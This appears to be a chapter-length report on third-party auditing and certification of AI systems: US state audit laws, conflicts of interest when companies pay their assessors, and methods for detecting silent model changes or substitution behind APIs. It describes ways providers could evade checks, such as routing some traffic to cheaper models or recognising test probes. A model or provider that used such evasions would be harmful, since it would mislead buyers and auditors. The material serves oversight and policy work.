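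Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test how much every model helps with biological weapons and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 80. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests and added the safeguards. But if 80 is much too high, the developer could follow its framework, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a similar weakness.

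The audit could be more useful for checking the developer's honesty. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The auditor checks compliance with this ban, among other duties, so it could compare the developer's public claims with its internal results. If a system card reported one successful attack and the records showed 20, the auditor would have clear evidence of a problem.

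Illinois officials might not see all of that evidence, because the developer sends them a redacted report. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. It must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

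An unfavorable audit does not automatically stop a release. Audits are annual, so a developer could release a model in February and not be audited again until December. Before or at release, a large developer only has to publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outsiders were involved.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to get an audit or follow the framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. Private citizens can't sue under the Act. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. The fine could also be about the same as the cost of a thorough audit, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that their second level of assurance costs roughly $1 million or more. A company that cared only about money would have little reason to get an audit the first time.

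### California regulates the assessors

In June 2025, a California expert group on frontier AI called third-party risk assessments essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). On 9 September 2026, the state enacted two laws about the people who carry out such assessments, but neither requires developers to hire them.

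California's SB 813 creates a status, "independent verification organisation" (IVO), for private assessors. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the requirements and criteria for this status. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess.

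IVOs can charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency also has to set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking into account problems such as false information, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

SB 813 doesn't contain a safety standard for AI. The agency will convene working groups of safety experts, engineers from competing AI companies and others to help identify standards. Each IVO proposes its own methods, so two IVOs could examine the same chatbot quite differently. Some people think competition between private assessors will produce better methods, while others expect it to reward the least demanding assessor.

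Using an IVO is voluntary, and California does not endorse the systems that IVOs assess. In a lawsuit against a developer, the court can still consider an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813, but the audit doesn't settle the case. If a patient sues over dangerous advice from a medical chatbot, for example, the patient could show that the developer changed the model after the audit.

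AB 1405 applies to a narrower kind of work, a "covered AI audit", which it defines as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An ordinary test of how well the refund chatbot answers questions would probably fall outside this definition.

The agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors can offer, sell or conduct covered audits, which makes registration a kind of licence under the definition used earlier. To register, an auditor submits its procedures, the standards it uses and any accreditations it holds, and pays an annual fee. Registration is weak evidence of competence because the law doesn't require the agency to test the auditor's skills first.

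Registered auditors must follow rules on competence and independence. They can't audit their own work, so a consultant that designed the refund chatbot's safety controls couldn't perform a covered audit of them. They also can't staff an audit with anyone who worked on its subject matter for the client in a responsible role during the previous 12 months.

Lawmakers weakened one of the rules, which would originally have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the client can ask for a job as soon as the audit ends, and so still has a reason to be lenient.

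The audit report must state the audit's limits, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. If a developer refused to show its incident records, for example, the report would have to mention that. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the client but does not require anyone to publish it, so a buyer may need to ask for a copy.

Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from some of the rules, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

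| Law | Who must act | Who may assess | What the assessor checks | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | A state office | Large developers, using what they report | A fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers; only large ones need an audit | A competent, independent auditor the developer chooses | Compliance with the Act's framework and reporting duties | A fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million; no automatic ban on release |
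| California, SB 813 | The state agency and assessors that want IVO status | IVOs that the agency designates | Risks of an AI system, if its developer asks | Loss of IVO status for the assessor |
| California, AB 1405 | Auditors that sell covered audits | Registered auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

### How the state and federal rules fit together

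Illinois will require developers to hire auditors from 1 January 2028, before California's system is fully running. California's deadline for setting the IVO criteria is the same day, and its deadline for the registry is a year later. The first Illinois audits will therefore probably go to firms that no state has approved. An Illinois developer could later choose a California IVO, but Illinois law doesn't require this.

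Illinois may also let developers follow federal rules instead of its own. A federal law, regulation or guidance document would qualify only if it required incident reporting and independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's, among other conditions. The framework under Executive Order 14409 doesn't appear to qualify, because it is only known to include cyber assessments by the government. The White House Accord mentions outside auditors, but it is a voluntary pledge without a detailed audit standard.

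Congress has not replaced these state rules with a national system. MLex (2026) reported in September that California's governor and major AI companies were asking Congress for national standards, but that federal legislation had stalled. MLex expects other states to introduce similar audit laws in 2027.

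## What happens when the assessed company pays the assessor

Under the Illinois audit law, a large AI developer can't make its auditor's pay depend on a favourable report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. Most certifiers of ordinary AI products are also hired by the companies they assess.

An assessor can profit from leniency without taking a bribe. Suppose it charges the maker of the refund chatbot 20,000 euros a year. If it fails the chatbot, the maker may switch to a rival assessor, and it loses that fee every year from then on. If it passes a chatbot that should have failed, it keeps the fee and may gain work from other makers who hear that it is easy to please. The shops pay for the unauthorised refunds, perhaps two years later, and may never learn that the assessor skipped half the tests.

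Assessors also have reasons to be strict, since a lax one could lose its reputation or accreditation, or be sued. But in several well-known cases these threats came too late or were too weak.

### Rating agencies, Enron's auditor and PIP's certifier

Credit rating agencies judge how likely the issuer of a bond is to repay it. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate each bundle. Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the highest rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the agency Moody's rated about 30 mortgage-related securities AAA every working day in 2006. About 83% of the mortgage securities rated AAA that year later lost that rating.

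Honest rating agencies would also have made mistakes, because few people expected house prices to fall so far. Strobl and Xia provide more direct evidence that payment matters. They compared the ratings that companies received from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites this comparison in a footnote.

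In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen would have put both sources of income at risk by refusing to approve Enron's accounts. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen's other clients soon left.

Losing its reputation destroyed Andersen, but only after thousands of Enron's employees had lost their jobs and pensions. Scholl doubts that large accounting firms still face the same threat, because governments don't want to reduce the number of firms any further. He cites the accountants for FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, who were fined just $745,000.

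The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never checked PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women already had PIP implants.

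The PIP case is weaker evidence about payment. PIP set out to deceive its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and nobody has shown that the certifier was lenient to keep a client. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. But when the rules require so little, a certifier that insists on surprise visits and laboratory tests will cost its clients more than its rivals do. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory for companies that make such devices.

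### Who applies for a certificate

Payment can also affect which companies apply. A company with a poor product may badly want a certificate, while one whose chatbot already has a good reputation may not need it. If the assessor doesn't look closely, the certified products can end up worse than the rest, which economists call adverse selection.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied TRUSTe, a company that certified websites. Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year and could then display its seal. To find out how sites behaved, Edelman analysed about half a million of the most popular ones using data from SiteAdvisor, an automated service. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in every form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered and checked for spyware.

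| SiteAdvisor's finding | Certified by TRUSTe | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's comparison, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. The difference remained when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

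TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because turning away 12% of applicants doesn't help much if bad sites are far more likely to apply. TRUSTe also pointed out that two sites Edelman had criticised no longer had its seal, which Edelman (2006) accepted.

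TRUSTe's better defence was that its rules dealt mainly with privacy policies and did not restrict junk mail or software downloads, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman chose the tests because they measured what visitors cared about, but he was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe's record on complaints is harder to defend. It received 3,416 after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

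The seal also seems to have lost value over time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. The 2006 figure is lower than 5.4% because it includes less popular sites. Edelman had no data on how the sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that their behavior had not changed. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit because visitors were slow to notice the difference.

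BBBOnLine, a rival seal, had stricter requirements. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the study (1.0%) were untrustworthy, but the sample was too small to be sure that its sites were better than average. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and issued only 631 privacy certificates. It later closed the programme to new members, and TRUSTe's easier-to-get seal outlasted it.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that may cause heavy pollution must hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. The state already had safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, each audit team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

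These safeguards didn't work. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Auditors often reported figures just below the limit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the measurements usually cost, so some auditors probably didn't take them all.

Duflo and colleagues tested a different system on 473 factories, choosing at random which ones would use it. The state's pollution regulator approved the changes and joined the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

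| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | A random 20%, by independent engineers |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

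False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution for the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because of how the regulator set penalties. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a factory's electricity, in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its responses to readings slightly over the limit. More accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but gave the others very little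 reason to do so.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers who repeat the measurements might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Pooled funding, random assignment and limits on ownership

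Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, that would be about $10–50 million per company, enough for several audits at AVERI's second level of assurance.

An independent non-profit would run the fund, but Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. The forum's own approach leaves more to developers. In its report on outside assessments, it says that developers may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). That may produce useful tests, but the developer still chooses the assessor and decides when it starts work.

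A fund would still leave evaluators dependent on developers for access, as METR is now. An evaluator with other work is in a stronger position. A member of Redwood Research wrote, in a discussion of the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, that losing official relationships with AI developers would be disappointing but would not threaten Redwood's existence.

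Random assignment is easier for ordinary AI products than for frontier models, because more assessors can test them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, although outside assessors are a relatively small part of it. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and each newly assigned assessor would need time to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex cases like this.

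Even if clients still chose their assessors, an accreditation body could, for example, have another laboratory repeat a random 20% of chatbot tests. An assessor who falsified ten reports would then have about an 11% chance of escaping every repeat test (0.8¹⁰). But Duflo and colleagues think repeat tests alone would be a weak incentive, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Repeat tests also require repeatable results. Two laboratories can both measure how often a chatbot gets refunds wrong, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a model could replace experts in biological weapons.

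Limits on ownership address a narrower problem. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors' staff may include former AI company employees who still own shares they can't yet sell. Banning such holdings would remove one reason to be lenient, but an assessor could still be lenient to win next year's contract. Ownership ties can also be indirect. VentureBeat reports that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, invested in AIUC, which could be asked to certify agents that use Anthropic's models. The investment doesn't show that AIUC favours those agents, but a buyer would want to know about it.

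### Liability and insurance

Liability would make assessors pay for some of the harm caused by a lax certificate. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates. Edelman suggests that a certifier should face negligence claims if it fails to take reasonable care. An assessor could then have to compensate the shops if it skipped the tests, but not if it tested carefully and missed a well-hidden fault.

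Making assessors liable for damage works better for systems like refund chatbots than for systems that could cause a catastrophe. An assessor with 5 million euros can't pay for 500 million euros of damage, so the threat of a claim larger than it can pay gives it no added reason to be careful. Assessors might also respond to liability by charging more, or by writing certificates so narrow that nobody could sue over them.

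AIUC tests and certifies AI agents against its own standard and also sells insurance for them. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this to the rating agencies' business model and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. For example, a stricter standard could mean AIUC sells fewer certificates and policies.

AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, defend this arrangement in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host has invested in the company. They argue that an insurer wants a strict enough standard because it pays when an agent causes a loss, but not one so strict that nobody would buy the policy. They point to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which they say wrote rules for safer buildings and sent people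 to inspect them.

This is a better incentive than the rating agencies had, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose AIUC would receive $50,000 for certifying and insuring a weak agent. The agent has a 3% chance of causing $5 million of harm, and the policy pays up to $1 million. AIUC's expected payout is $30,000, so it makes an average profit of $20,000, while the expected harm is $150,000. If another insurer pays the claims, AIUC's incentive to be strict could be weaker still.

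Insurers also have very little data on losses caused by AI agents. Dattani says that many companies absorb small losses, so insurers never hear about them. AIUC wants to use results from hostile tests to help set prices. That is a reasonable start, but an insurer needs to know how often agents that fail a test later cause a loss, which only experience can show.

Insurers can have a lot of control over companies that can't operate without insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. When tankers carrying Iranian oil could not get it, Iran's exports fell sharply. There is no general requirement to insure AI agents, though Kvist told Fortune (2025) that he expects insurance for them to become mainstream within a few years. If insurers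 withdraw from AI, as CSIS describes, fewer developers will have to satisfy an insurer.

### The argument over private verifiers

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a larger role for private assessors. They argued that governments lack the specialised knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Under their plan, the government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

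The non-profit Fathom proposes a similar system of independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those certified by an IVO would get partial protection from some lawsuits. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that IVOs would keep technical facts separate from political choices. California's version, SB 813, doesn't include this protection.

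Scholl thinks competition would undermine both plans. Developers would prefer IVOs that certified quickly and cheaply, so an IVO that did more than the government's minimum would lose clients. He adds that buyers wouldn't necessarily object, because some would rather have more features than more safety checks, and much of the harm could fall on other people. Government certification also didn't stop the rating agencies from being lenient. He also criticizes Fathom's version for not letting an IVO impose meaningful penalties on a developer short of dropping it as a client and losing the fee.

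Judging verifiers by outcomes is less of a safeguard when accidents are rare. Suppose a lax IVO has ten clients, each with a 3% chance of a serious accident in any year. It would have about a 40% chance of going three years without one. A strict IVO with ten clients, each with a 1% chance, would have about a 74% chance. A government that looked only at accidents often couldn't tell the two apart.

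Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition meant to produce better methods. The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial answer, because auditors there could earn more by being accurate. In the second year, the most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Verifiers of refund chatbots could also compete on accuracy, since repeat tests would show which of them had missed failures. Scholl's objection is much harder to answer for catastrophic risks from frontier models, because nobody has an equivalent way to measure verifiers' accuracy there.

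### Conditions for a sound assessment

Paying assessors differently doesn't ensure that they examine the right thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a US non-profit, recommends first settling the purpose of an assessment, then deciding how independent and specific it should be. For example, a developer looking for bugs can use its own staff, while a buyer deciding whether to believe the developer's claims needs someone the developer doesn't control. The Center also warns against making assessments so specific that they leave out broader questions. Assessors should disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined.

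The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and considers whether making it a profession would help. Shared training and rules could make assessors' work more consistent. But Andersen's auditors already belonged to a profession with examinations and rules, so AI assurance would also need changes to who hires and pays the assessor.

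In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Assigning those auditors at random and paying them from a central fund might make their reports more honest, but the auditors would still be answering the same narrow questions.

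## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

Under the scope statement for the hospital's triage assistant, the certificate ends early if anyone changes the model, instructions, protocol or access rights without approval. For that condition to work, someone has to notice a change and decide whether it matters.

### What can change and what a buyer can see

Suppose the shop uses the refund chatbot over the internet, and the chatbot's maker rents the language model from another company. At least six things could change after the assessor issues a certificate. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation.

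| What can change | Example | What the shop can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's provider retrains or compresses it | Usually only the model's name |
| System prompt | The maker tells the chatbot to be stricter about late returns | Nothing, unless the maker shares it |
| Tools | The maker connects new payment software | Only the tools that the shop connects itself |
| Retrieval data | Someone replaces the returns policy that the chatbot looks up | The shop's own documents |
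| Safeguards | The maker loosens a filter that blocked honest customers | Only the effects, such as fewer refusals |
| Users | The shop starts selling in Poland | Almost everything, often before the maker knows |

A model's answers can also change while its weights stay the same, because of faults in the computers that run it or changes to its system prompt. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok three times, because of rogue employees or a bad update.

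### Checking that the system is the one tested

The simplest precaution is version pinning, which means requesting a dated version of a model instead of whichever is newest. This should prevent surprise upgrades, but the buyer has to trust the provider to keep serving the same version.

Signed hashes give stronger evidence. An assessor can sign a list of hashes (a type of checksum) for the weights, system prompt, tool settings and filters. Anyone who has the files can then check them against the list, but the shop doesn't have them. If the provider sends the shop a correct hash, that shows only that the provider has the right file, not that it used the file to answer customers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model it is running, but providers would have to adopt it.

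A buyer without access to the files can use repeat probes to check whether a model has changed, sending the same inputs at intervals and comparing the answers. The comparison has to be statistical because answers vary by chance. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given input with the same word. But for some inputs, two words are almost exactly tied, so the model may start with either. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues find such inputs by sending many random ones three times each, then use them to check for changes. They found suitable inputs for most of the 131 endpoints they tested (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model).

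A probe can't show whether the new version is better or worse, so an alarm should lead to a fuller test. A dishonest provider could also recognise the probes and send only those to the certified model. Probes that look like ordinary customer questions are harder to recognise.

### What studies of model substitution found

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Providers may compress a model to save money, add a hidden watermark to its text or get a setting wrong, so the differences don't prove that anyone swapped the model.

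In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for model changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recording the probabilities that each model gave to possible first words of its answer. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The overall rate was about 0.9 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so many endpoints could change between two annual audits. No provider confirmed a change, but Nebius AI said that it makes changes regularly.

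The evidence is more worrying for unofficial resellers, which some people use because the official service is expensive or unavailable in their country. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. In a controlled trial, the check wrongly failed 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model, so about one false failure would be expected among 24. But in four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and 37% through the resellers.

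A provider could also send only some questions to a cheaper model. Suppose the refund chatbot answers 97% of questions correctly with the certified model and 80% with the cheaper one. If a tenth of the questions go to the cheaper model, the chatbot answers 95.3% correctly overall, which still meets the 95% pass mark.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for detecting when a provider substitutes another model for the one it advertises. The test counts answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give, after allowing for differences in the provider's settings. It uses 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. It never detected it in one trial, where the substitute was an earlier release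 of the same model. The tester needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use the test on closed models such as Claude.

These studies give buyers good reason to check resellers and companies that host other developers' models. They contain much less evidence that leading developers secretly replace models on their own services.

### Substantial modification under EU law

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change after release counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the modified system as a new one.

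The Act's definition covers changes that affect compliance, but the preamble refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. A cautious provider would follow the preamble.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover them. The retailer would then legally become the system's provider and take on the provider's duties, including a new assessment.

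Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications or lower the score needed for an interview. The supplier might replace the underlying language model. Schnurr thinks each of these changes could affect the tool's risks, but whether a change counts as substantial depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this question.

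Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. An assessor shouldn't accept a plan that contains only "we may update the model", because that wording would cover almost any change.

Certificates for AI agents are also hard to keep valid because an agent's behaviour can shift as it stores memories or learns from users. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that providers need to define the limits of an agent's tools and memory and keep records that let them replay its actions. Otherwise, they can't tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation.

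### Treating a system as the same within agreed limits

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a more measurable test. A system remains the same if it keeps the same function, the same requirements for good performance, and the same overall level of trustworthiness. To define that level, Ferrario combines measures such as accuracy and safety, then divides the results into a few bands, called plateaus. Small changes within a band don't matter, but moving to another band is a reason to consider a new assessment.

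For example, suppose the triage assistant's supplier releases an update that improves accuracy on clear descriptions of symptoms but makes the assistant less robust, meaning that it does worse on descriptions with gaps or spelling mistakes.

| Measure | Certified version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on clear descriptions | 92% | 97% |
| Correct on unclear descriptions | 88% | 84% |
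| Average of the two | 90% | 90.5% |

Under Ferrario's test, whether the updated assistant counts as the same system depends on how the supplier combines the measures. If the top band requires an average of at least 90%, it is still the same system. If the band requires at least 85% on each measure, the assistant no longer qualifies for the band and may need a new assessment.

The update makes the assistant 5 points more accurate when patients write clear descriptions and 4 points less accurate when they write unclear ones, so overall accuracy falls if more than about 56% of descriptions are unclear. A supplier that tested mostly on clear descriptions could easily miss this.

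Ferrario prefers a combined score because judging every measure separately could trigger needless assessments. He compares this score to a car's roadworthiness certificate, which condenses many checks into one judgement. He also wants suppliers to declare and justify their rule for combining the measures before they test an update, so that they can't choose whichever rule lets it pass. The AI Act requires both accuracy and robustness, so a good average wouldn't excuse a system that was not robust enough.

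Bands also create odd results at their edges. A system could slip from 99% to 90% over several years and still count as the same system, while a fall from 90.1% to 89.9% would make it a different one. Under Ferrario's formal definition, a system that improved enough to enter a higher band would also count as a different one. He presents the proposal as a way of thinking about audits and has not tested it as a compliance procedure.

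The same test can compare copies of a system. In one of Ferrario's examples, a supplier has sold a triage system to twelve healthcare institutions, and engineers at one hospital have modified their copy. If that copy fails, the other institutions need to know whether theirs could fail too. Ferrario would compare the copies' purpose, requirements and current performance before applying evidence from one to another.

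### Planning changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI submit a predetermined change control plan when they seek approval for a device. The plan lists the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test each one and what result each must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without seeking approval again. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that under the FDA's non-binding guidance, a maker should not introduce a change that fails its criteria, but should record it.

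A plan for the triage assistant might include the following.

| Change | Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on recent patients | 2,000 new cases, 500 of them urgent | Misses no more than 2% of urgent cases; at least 85% correct on unclear descriptions |
| Clearer wording of the advice to nurses | Trial with 30 nurses | No nurse misreads an urgency level |
| A different language model | Outside the plan | New assessment |

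This plan would block the update in the earlier example, because 84% is below the minimum for unclear descriptions. The EU's exception for planned changes works similarly, and the provider describes those changes in its technical documentation.

A change to one AI system can follow the plan and still cause problems in another system that uses its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first system's maker retrains it as planned, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's maker tested it with the old estimates, so it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. The hospital should therefore retest connected systems together, which neither maker can easily do alone.

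### How often to check

Annual surveillance audits under ISO/IEC 42001 check the organisation's procedures, while AIUC-1's quarterly retests check the agent itself. A harmful change can go undetected for a year between audits, compared with three months between retests.

If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, it will be in place for an average of six months before the next annual audit, or about six weeks before the next quarterly retest, and the auditor or tester may still miss it. Automated probes can run every hour, but they also produce false alarms. API-TAIL wrongly flagged one honest endpoint in 6.9% of simulated checks. At that rate, a weekly check would produce three or four false alarms a year, so an alarm should lead to a retest before any suspension.

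### When to suspend a certificate

Suspension makes a certificate temporarily invalid, and withdrawal ends it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers of management systems to suspend a certificate if the client seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or doesn't allow surveillance audits. A certificate for an AI product needs more specific triggers, such as these for the refund chatbot.

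| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A probe suggests that the model has changed | Ask the maker what changed and repeat the main tests |
| The maker changes the model, tools or safeguards without the required approval | Suspend until the assessor has tested the new version |
| The chatbot pays a refund above 50 euros | Suspend immediately and switch off automatic refunds |
| The maker misses a retest or refuses access | Suspend |
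| The maker hides a change or can't fix a serious fault by the deadline | Withdraw |

The maker should tell the assessor and every customer using the affected version, and the assessor should update a public register. Otherwise, a shop could rely on a suspended certificate for months. Under the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must tell the authorities and any notified body that issued a certificate.

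Buyers also need a plan for working without the system. The hospital's nurses should be able to return to ordinary triage the same day, and the shop should have staff who can approve refunds.

### What records to keep

A buyer should keep the certificate, its full scope statement, the supplier's change notices and the results of its own probes, including the exact inputs and answers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that providers log the date of each change, the person responsible and the justification. Buyers can do the same for their own changes, such as uploading a new returns policy or giving the chatbot access to more customer records.

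The buyer's log should also show which version was running at any time. If a customer complains in June about a refund decision from March, the shop needs to know which model, instructions and policy the chatbot was using then, and whether the certificate covered them.
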